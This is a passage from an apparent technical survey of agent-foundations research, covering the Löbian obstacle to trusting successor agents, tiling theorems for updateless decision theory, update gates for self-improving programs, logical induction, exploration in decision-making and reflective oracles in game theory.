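The agents now take an action only if T proves that the action will keep the alarm silent for the next κ steps. Suppose a successor takes over after one step. It will act only on a proof that the alarm will stay silent for κ steps from then on, and the axiom lets the first agent conclude from this that the alarm will stay silent for κ − 1 of those steps. The first agent checks the present step itself, which brings the total to the κ steps its rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

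T is sound whatever number κ stands for. The axioms are trivially true if κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then any φ(κ) that T proves holds for n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1.

The weakness is that T cannot prove κ > 0. If it could, the axiom for φ = ⊥ would give T a proof of its own consistency. So if the successor proves that some program halts, the first agent can infer only that the program halts if κ > 0. It can rely on its successor to guard the alarm, but not to prove mathematical results for it. In effect, κ is the number of levels of trust that remain, as in the chain from PA+3, but its value is not fixed. The approach also works only for goals that the agents can divide into deadlines. An outside observer who knows that T is sound for every κ can conclude that the alarm will never go off, but the agents cannot prove this in T.

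### Logics of knowledge and belief

Another approach is to weaken the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this approach to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe ideal agents. In these logics, Bφ means "the agent believes φ" and Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The proof of Löb's theorem works for B if the language has self-referential sentences and B obeys the same three conditions as provability. One of these conditions, internal necessitation, becomes positive introspection, which says that an agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ.

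The standard logic of belief, KD45, meets all three conditions and adds the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction (B⊥ → ⊥). By necessitation the agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which the axiom rules out. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, include Kφ → φ, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every statement.

Ahrenbach therefore replaces positive introspection with the principle that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ. A weaker variant requires only that its knowledge leaves this open. Small models show that Löb's theorem does not follow in either logic.

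But for knowledge, the repair fails if the language actually contains self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach argues it must. Both logics keep Kφ → φ and necessitation. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know R". If the agent knew R, then R would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know R. Since R states exactly this, R is a theorem. By necessitation the agent knows R, which is a contradiction, so no sentence in Ahrenbach's models could behave like R. This argument goes back to the logician Richard Montague in 1963 and uses neither positive introspection nor Löb's theorem.

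The belief operator avoids the contradiction because the logic does not say that beliefs are true. But then an agent has no general reason to rely on its own later beliefs, and if we add the rule that it believes its beliefs are true, a similar contradiction returns. A proof-based agent can't drop positive introspection in any case, because a machine that has a proof can check it. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma might help them cooperate, because it does not use positive introspection.

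### Trust based on expected value

Löb's theorem threatens an agent much less if the agent reasons with probabilities, an observation that Demski and colleagues credit to Armstrong (2013). Let □A now mean "I give A a probability of at least 0.9". An agent can know that it gives every contradiction probability 0, which makes □⊥ false. It can then prove □⊥ → ⊥ without becoming inconsistent the way a proof system would.

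Löb's proof fails here at internal necessitation, because an agent can't always know its own probabilities exactly. If it gives B a probability of exactly 0.9, it may be confident that the probability is above 0.89 but not that it is at least 0.9. The self-referential sentence in the proof refers to the exact threshold, so near-certainty that the probability exceeds a slightly lower threshold is not enough.

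Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not prove that such an agent would trust itself. Demski and colleagues attempt such a proof for updateless decision theory (UDT). In their terms, an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves to act without modification.

Their agent chooses an action for each observation it might make, and a policy is a complete list of these choices. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also force the agent's choices at other observations. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, like a robot only pretending to resolder its circuits. Any self-modifying policy therefore has an unmodified twin, which uses the imitations and makes the same choices without being forced.

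Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, the version that picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its unmodified twin. No self-modifying policy can then be strictly better than every unmodified one. The proof is sound but of little interest, as Demski and colleagues say. The agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

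UDT 1.0 does face later decisions because it chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which it pressed, and chooses again knowing this is the second round. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability p to pressing green in the other round, green has an expected value of $10p and red $5(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is below one third. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

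Theorem 2 rules this out by assumption. It again assumes fairness, and adds a coordination assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. The twin of its policy is just as good overall, so the agent must judge the twin's unmodified action there to be at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues concede that the result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption, which in effect amounts to assuming that the agent thinks well of its own decisions.

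In Theorem 3 the agent reasons about its own decision procedure instead. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action forces just one choice, at a different observation, and what it forces is not a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as performing the imitation and making that choice freely.
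- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" as from the best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action it would choose on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will do.

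Consider an action m that forces the later choice b. The proof compares expected utilities, where "now" covers only unmodified actions.

1. The value of m equals the value of its imitation now and b later, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of an action now and an action later.
3. That is at most the value of the best action now together with "whichever later action belongs to the best pair", by Faith in Joint Argmax.
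4. Action Coordination lets us replace the quoted phrase with "whatever UDT 1.0 chooses later".
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure lets us drop the phrase, since the agent is already certain of it.

The remaining value is that of the best unmodified action now, so the agent does not strictly prefer m. The agent reaches this result without predicting its later action, as the Vingean principle requires.

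The weak point is Faith in Joint Argmax, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "rather strong". The agent need not know which later action it will calculate to be best, but it must value that action as highly as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and describe it as "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

To see how the assumption can fail, suppose an agent will later choose between L and R. It estimates the value of L at 8 and R at 5, but it is unsure of these estimates and gives only a 75% chance that L comes out ahead. If learning the ranking would tell it nothing else, it expects 0.75 · 8 + 0.25 · 5 = 7.25 from choosing "whichever comes out ahead", compared with 8 from forcing L now. The agent would give up as much as 0.75 in value to force L, even though its later self would have chosen L anyway.

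Demski and colleagues present the theorems as sketches. They expect that the restriction to one forced choice can be relaxed, though not entirely, because an agent can never observe the full results of changing itself permanently. They also want a realistic account of how an agent could estimate its own estimates, which is a problem of logical uncertainty. The theorem's statement implies two further limits. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may be indifferent, and so might do it anyway. And the assumptions are about what the agent expects, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs can satisfy them too. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has no reason, given its own expectations, to override its later self, but it doesn't establish that the later self reasons well.

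An unsigned and undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, covers the case where the faith is slightly misplaced. If the assumption fails by at most ε, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε, because the other steps do not magnify the error. In the example, the assumption fails by 0.75, and the agent would give up exactly that much to modify itself. The follow-up then argues that if the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards, the error averages out to zero over time. This result requires much more, either special conditions on how the two choices interact or a commitment to keep trying every pair of actions, ever more rarely. It also offers limited reassurance, since an agent could make an irreversible change early on, while its error is still large.

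### Proofs about self-improvement in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of logic to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) restates Löb's theorem, without extending it, as a limit on what a system can verify about itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct programs that simulate and rewrite their own code, and prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. They address the Löbian obstacle with a weaker goal, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

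In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove new theorems about a related but different question. They consider a "gate", a program that always halts and decides whether a proposed update should replace the current agent. An agent scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. No gate can accept exactly the updates that raise the score. Any given gate fails when the current agent scores 0 and the proposed update runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate either accepts a useless update or rejects a good one. A similar argument defeats any program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

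Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. None of their proofs uses Löb's theorem. They show that a gate that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement in a sound system never accepts a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones, because a machine can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones. This result assumes from outside the proof system that the system is sound. An agent that had to justify the gate to itself would still face the Löbian obstacle.

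If each test has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, a gate can test every proposal and measure its score correctly. Moser and colleagues show that this can still go wrong over many rounds. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, even though the gate measured correctly at every step. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

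## How can an agent put probabilities on mathematical facts it has not proved?

The trust theorems of Demski and colleagues concern an agent that has expectations about the results of its own later calculations. Ordinary probability theory rules out such expectations because it requires logical omniscience. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so anyone who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A probability of 10% would be more sensible for someone who hasn't worked out the digit, but it violates these laws.

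*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and traces the complaint to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The standard argument for the laws of probability does not help. It shows that a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can win for certain against anyone who gives that digit a probability of 10%, so by this test everyone who has computed less than the bookmaker is irrational.

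### Relaxing the laws

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the law about implication should bind people only once they have found the implication. This allows a probability of 10% for the digit, but it also allows 90%, because it gives no guidance on what to believe before a proof is found. In 2004 Haim Gaifman restricted a person's probabilities to a limited stock of sentences and required them to respect only the implications that the person's limited reasoning can deduce. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane kept the laws as an ideal in 2012 and measured how far a person's odds fall short of it. They argued that even someone with incoherent odds can learn about a mathematical constant by ordinary Bayesian updating on random samples. For instance, one can estimate pi by scattering points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle. But mathematicians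 mostly learn by relating a conjecture to other facts, and none of these proposals includes a procedure for doing that.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons about itself also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and this self-reference causes problems. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that a language that could define its own truth could also express the liar paradox, using a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not true.

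In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a probability distribution can come very close to describing itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran the workshop where they did the work, announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Let Pr be the distribution and let P be a symbol in its language that stands for Pr. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

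if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

A fixed-point theorem shows that some coherent distribution satisfies it. Let G be a liar sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose Pr(G) is below 1, and choose a fraction b between the two. By the principle, the distribution is certain that P(G) < b.
2. It is then certain that P(G) < 1, which is G. So Pr(G) = 1, contradicting the supposition.
3. Therefore Pr(G) = 1, and the distribution is certain that P(G) < 1.
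4. By the principle, it is also certain that P(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1.

The distribution thus describes P(G) as less than 1 by an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than any positive fraction. The true value is exactly 1, so the description is off by that infinitesimal.

This solution gives up exact self-knowledge and certainty about the principle itself. The distribution gives probability 1 to the claim that some number b lies between P(G) and 1. It cannot also give probability 1 to the claims that P obeys the laws of probability and that the principle holds for every such b. Together, these claims would imply that P gives "P(G) < b" probability 1 and therefore gives G probability 1, which contradicts P(G) < 1. The proof also provides no way to compute the distribution. Because the distribution is coherent, it gives every theorem probability 1, so it does not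 help with the digit of pi.

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) shows that exact introspection has to be given up. This is the principle that if Pr(A) = 1, then it is certain that Pr(A) = 1. The paper starts with the usual laws of probability for a language that can express the probabilities of its own sentences, and adds the rule that every theorem has probability 1. Adding exact introspection as well leads to a contradiction, much as in Montague's argument about knowledge. The argument uses a sentence L equivalent to "Pr(L) is not 1", but introspection replaces Montague's principle that whatever the agent knows is true. If Pr(L) were 1, introspection would make it certain that L is false, so L would have probability both 1 and 0.

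Cieśliński and his co-authors also show, in a result that resembles the limits on proof systems, that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves has probability 1, even though its rule gives every theorem that probability. Let F be equivalent to "the system proves F, but F does not have probability 1". If the system proved the general claim, it would refute F, and by its rule it would then prove that F has probability 0. From the general claim it would then prove that it does not prove F, but no consistent system of this kind can prove that any sentence is unprovable. They leave open whether a consistent system could prove the weaker claim that the probability of A, given that the system proves A, is 1.

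*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) takes a rival approach, in which a troublesome sentence may have no definite probability, only the full range from 0 to 1.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and his co-authors return to the Dutch book and limit the bookmaker. In their model, a reasoner revises its probabilities every day, and only a bookmaker with limited computing time may bet against it. The model has three parts:

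- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n it might have published every theorem that PA proves in at most n characters.
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
- A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day, in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. The strategy fixes how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far.

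We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems published by then true. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its possible losses stay within some fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

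Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the deductive process publishes the theorem, then gains 50 cents a day, and so exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. Once "A or B" is published, a trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every truth assignment consistent with the published theorems.

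Strategies must be continuous, meaning that a small change in prices changes the order only slightly. A sentence can be equivalent to the claim that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. A continuous strategy that buys at some price and sells at a higher one must have a price in between at which it does neither.

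### Building the market

A computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The construction begins with a single trader. A function takes the price of each sentence the trader deals in, adds the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit whichever sentences are true. A program can search for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below $1.

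The next step combines all efficient traders into one. An algorithm can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. For each trader k and each whole number b, the construction makes a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars, and gives that copy a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, so each day's calculation is finite. The weighted losses of all the copies can't exceed $2 in total. If any one trader could exploit the market, some budgeted copy of it would gain without limit. The combined trader would then gain without limit too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and loses at most $2 on the rest.

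Finally, the market sets its prices each day to keep the combined trader's total gain below $1, so no trader in it exploits the market.

### What the criterion guarantees

Each guarantee is proved by showing that if it failed, an efficient trader could profit from the failure. For example, every price converges, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0.

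A much cruder procedure could also reach the right limit for theorems, by giving every sentence probability 0 and raising each theorem to 1 when a proof appears. The logical inductor recognises patterns before the proofs appear. Suppose a program quickly writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. The probability assigned to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long its proof takes to appear. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

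The inductor's probabilities also come to respect relations between sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. By day n, well before anyone could finish running the program on input n, the inductor gives nearly full probability to the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2, and its probabilities for the three outputs add up to nearly 1.

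If there is no efficient way to predict a sequence, the inductor falls back on frequencies. Let the nth sentence be that a particular digit of pi is a 7, where the digit is so far out that nobody can compute it by day n. If no efficient method does better than chance on these digits, the price on day n tends to 10 cents, a sensible answer that ordinary probability theory does not allow.

Calibration is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Among the sentences that the inductor gives a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true settles at about 80% if it settles at all, but it may never settle. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit decides whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but after a long block of true sentences, well over half of the sentences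 so far are true, and the inductor looks badly calibrated.

### Beliefs about its own prices

The market is a computable process, so PA can express statements about its prices, and the inductor prices these statements too. For example, consider the claims, one for each day n, that the price of a certain sentence on day n is between 60 and 70 cents. The inductor gives a claim a probability near 1 when the price is inside that range by more than a small margin, and near 0 when it is outside by more than the margin. Both the margin and the error in these probabilities shrink towards zero as n grows. A logical inductor's errors in describing itself are therefore ordinary amounts that get smaller over time, unlike the infinitesimal errors of the 2013 distribution.

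The margin allows for paradoxical sentences. For each day n, let Xₙ be equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price kept falling well below 50 cents, Xₙ would be true on those days and a trader could profit by buying. If it kept rising well above 50 cents, Xₙ would be false and a trader could profit by selling. So the price on day n tends to 50 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can usefully predict which side it will fall on. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price tends to 80 cents. It must then fall just under the threshold about 80% of the time, as far as any efficient trader can tell, because a sentence with that price has to look about 80% likely to be true.

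An inductor's current prices also come to match the prices it expects to set later. It also trusts its later prices, roughly in that, given that it will later price A above 95 cents, it now gives A a probability of at least about 95%, even if it otherwise thinks A unlikely. The Löbian obstacle does not block this trust, because it is a forecast rather than a proof of soundness.

The word "roughly" is needed because exact trust would fail for some claims. Let A be the claim that A's own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so the inductor should not defer to that price. The exact theorem handles this with a blurred threshold, which gives only partial weight to a later price just above 50 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call the result "strong trust" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.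 It is strong in that it covers a very wide range of questions, but it holds only in the long run and may fail badly on any particular day.

### Consistent but unsound theories

None of these guarantees requires the underlying theory to be sound, because the value of traders' holdings depends only on which assignments fit the published theorems, not on whether those theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Consistency does matter, because the published theorems of an inconsistent theory eventually contradict one another, and then no assignment fits them. From that day on, there are no assignments with which to value holdings, so no trader's holdings can rise without limit and any prices meet the criterion.

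For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor over PA will by day n give a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer. Each of these claims is a theorem of PA, and a program can write them out quickly.

These theorems about limited searches are unimpressive by themselves, because a reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would get the same results. But given a program that quickly lists inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to assign a probability near 1 to the nth theory's inconsistency by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then.

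PA proves neither the unrestricted claim that PA is consistent nor its negation, so an inductor over PA gives the claim a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though most mathematicians accept it. If the price tended to 0, a trader with $1 could spend at most 50 cents on a first share, at most 25 cents on a second, and so on, and end up with as many shares as it liked. The published theorems never refute the claim, so some assignment of truth values consistent with them always makes every share worth $1, and the trader's possible gain would have no limit. A similar argument, with the trader selling shares, rules out a price that tends to 1. The argument does not determine the limiting probability, and nothing guarantees that it is high.

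Gaifman suggested in 1964 that as a reasoner sees more instances of a general law, its probability for the law should tend to 1. A reasoner that meets this requirement would become certain that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, since PA proves every instance of that claim. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) defines a distribution with this property, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate such a distribution. Garrabrant and his co-authors note that a computable reasoner cannot both be coherent in the limit and meet Gaifman's requirement, and they gave up the requirement.

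Now let the theory S be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. S is consistent, so the guarantees hold. The axiom is a theorem of S, so its price tends to $1 and the inductor becomes certain of a falsehood. Although nobody will ever find the contradiction, a trader who sells shares in the axiom at 99 cents does not profit, because every assignment that fits the theorems makes the share worth $1. The same inductor still learns that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols, for any computable f. So at each stage it gives almost no probability to finding a contradiction by any computable deadline, even as it becomes certain that a search will eventually succeed.

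| What the inductor prices | Over PA | Over PA+1 | Over S |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day n, "PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| "PA is consistent", in the limit | strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On day n, clear-cut claims about its own prices that day | increasingly accurate | increasingly accurate | increasingly accurate |

The last row is the same for all three theories because S can mislead the inductor only about searches that never end, and the computation of a sentence's price on a given day does end.

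The three columns are related by conditioning. Conditioning an inductor over PA on "PA is consistent" gives an inductor over PA+1, and conditioning it on the negation gives an inductor over S. The inductor over PA gives both statements some probability, and no theorem of PA will ever rule out either.

### Objections

The constructed inductor is far too slow to use, because each day it searches by brute force through lists of prices for one that a growing set of traders cannot beat. Garrabrant and his co-authors present it as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations, rather than as a program to run. They suggest that a version with a few simple traders and approximate prices might work in a limited domain, but did not test one.

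A more serious problem is that no program can compute, for every sentence, when a logical inductor's beliefs become good. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every sentence A and every margin, a day after which the price of A would stay within that margin of $1 if A were a theorem. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by searching for a proof of A and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the stated one on which the price is below $1 by more than that margin. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If A is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, so only the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no logical inductor has such a rule.

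The criterion also places no constraint on early beliefs. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, such as the first billion, with zeros or any other computable prices, the result is still a logical inductor. An agent acts on particular days, and the criterion guarantees nothing about its beliefs on any one of them. Particular inductors may behave well early on, but that would have to follow from their construction. For an agent that faces one irreversible decision, this lack of a guarantee is a more serious problem than slowness, because a faster computer would not fix it.

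There is also no way to make an inductor concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Inductors also don't settle how to evaluate counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. An inductor might form reasonable beliefs about such claims while the question is open, but no theorem guarantees it. Once the probability of the falsehood has fallen to 0, the inductor's definition of conditional probability sets every probability conditional on it to 1.

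## Can an agent with uncertain mathematical beliefs predict itself and choose well?

The simplest way to build an agent around a logical inductor is to let the inductor supply the probabilities that Dai's 2009 design left open. Each day the agent works out, for every action a, its expected payoff conditional on the sentence "I take a", and then takes the action with the highest value. The conditional expectation is a ratio of prices. If an action pays either 10 or nothing, for example, its value is

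10 · P(I take a and get 10) / P(I take a).

Suppose the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day, and the inductor assigns probability 0.999 to taking the 5 and 0.001 to taking the 10. Taking the 10 always pays 10, so "I take the 10 and get 10" should also have probability 0.001. If the inductor assigns it 0.0001 instead, the agent divides that by 0.001 and concludes that taking the 10 has only a 0.1 chance of paying 10. It therefore values the 10 at 1 and takes the 5, although the inductor's error was only 0.0009. Such errors shrink over time, but the probability of taking the 10 can shrink just as fast, so the agent's estimate of the 10's value may never improve.

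Traders may never correct the mistake. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets that taking the 10 would pay almost nothing, with the stakes returned if the agent takes the 5. The odds this trader sets lead the agent to take the 5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. There is therefore a logical inductor with which the agent settles on the 5 permanently. As with the spurious proofs of proof-based agents, the low estimate for the 10 stops the agent from taking it, which is the only way the estimate could be refuted.

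This particular failure would not occur in a stricter market that priced every theorem at $1 as soon as a proof appeared and kept its prices consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". "If I take the 10, I get 10" has a short proof, so the ratio would be correct as long as taking the 10 had a positive price. But an agent needs probabilities most in problems where it has no such proof.

### Exploration and its price

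Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every action. The agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below a small fixed number ε, and otherwise chooses by expected payoff. This is the chicken rule applied to probabilities. In the 5-and-10 problem, exploration gives the market evidence about the payoff of taking the 10, and the agent eventually takes the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

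An agent cannot undo some actions once it has tried them. In the discussion below *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Scott Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that explores by shutting itself off.

Exploration also interferes with other agents' predictions. Suppose the agent takes 5 or 10 as before, and also receives 100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking the 5. This is a Newcomb problem in which the predictor has the same information as the agent. If ε is 0.01, an agent that takes the 5 except when exploring gets 5 + 99 = 104 on 99% of days. On the other days it gets 10 + 99 = 109, because the inductor still gave a probability of 0.99 to its taking the 5. The market's estimates therefore come to favor the 10 by 5, and the agent switches to it. The predictions then adjust, and the agent ends up with 10 + 1 = 11 on most days.

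The agent does no better in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to match its move. If both start out cooperating, an unforeseen defection earns 3 instead of 2, so the agent learns to defect and its opponent learns to expect this. If the predictor in the Newcomb problem above were powerful enough to foresee exploration, taking the 5 while exploring would earn 105 and taking the 10 would earn only 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5 instead.

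Garrabrant also considers an agent that almost never explores, but learns by simulating worlds in which its random bits made it explore. This works only if nothing else in the environment responds to what the agent does in the simulated worlds. He thinks that giving the agent random bits that affect only its action amounts to giving it an account of what the action causes, which it was supposed to work out itself.

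Even then, trying each action separately can mislead the agent. Suppose it plays Matching Pennies, showing heads or tails and winning if the coins match. Its opponent knows the agent's probability p of showing heads, but not its actual move. The opponent shows heads if p is below one half, and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. An agent that has tried only "always heads" and "always tails" has lost every time. It might conclude that every mixture of the two always loses as well, even though setting p to one half would win half its games.

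### Reflective oracles

Suppose both players in Matching Pennies are deterministic programs that know each other's code and have unlimited computing time. They cannot both predict each other, because each would then play the winning reply, and no pair of moves wins for both. A halting oracle does not help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that use the oracle.

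Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can answer such questions because it answers some of them at random. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

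- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Only q = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets all these conditions at once.

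An agent can use this oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + u(1) − u(0)),

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Because the agent makes a single query and never runs its opponent, two such agents can refer to each other without going into an endless loop.

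In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the player who wants a match shows heads, and y the same probability for the other player. The oracle must tell the matching player to show heads if y is above one half, and the other player to show heads if x is below one half. If x were above one half, the other player would always show tails. The matching player would then always show tails too, so x would be 0, a contradiction. If x were below one half, the same reasoning would make it 1. So x must be one half, and so must y, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries correctly.

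The agents avoid the 5-and-10 problem because their designer supplies u(0) and u(1) from a version of the world program with a slot for the agent's action. Everything else, including the other players' moves, stays fixed when the action changes. This is causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Its drawback is that two identical copies will defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other's move as fixed.

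### Players who have to learn about each other

These agents know each other's programs. Players without this knowledge must learn from experience, and a Bayesian player can count on learning its opponent's strategy only if it gave that strategy some probability from the start. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that in a repeated game, players whose beliefs contain such a "grain of truth" end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

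The condition is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so the set of strategies that the players consider possible must contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. A small set can meet this requirement in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that its opponent will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. For a long time nobody found a large set with this property, and several theorems suggested that none existed.

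*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. This set includes every computable strategy, and it also includes best replies to beliefs about the whole set, because the oracle can compare the expected payoffs of two actions even when they are tied. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

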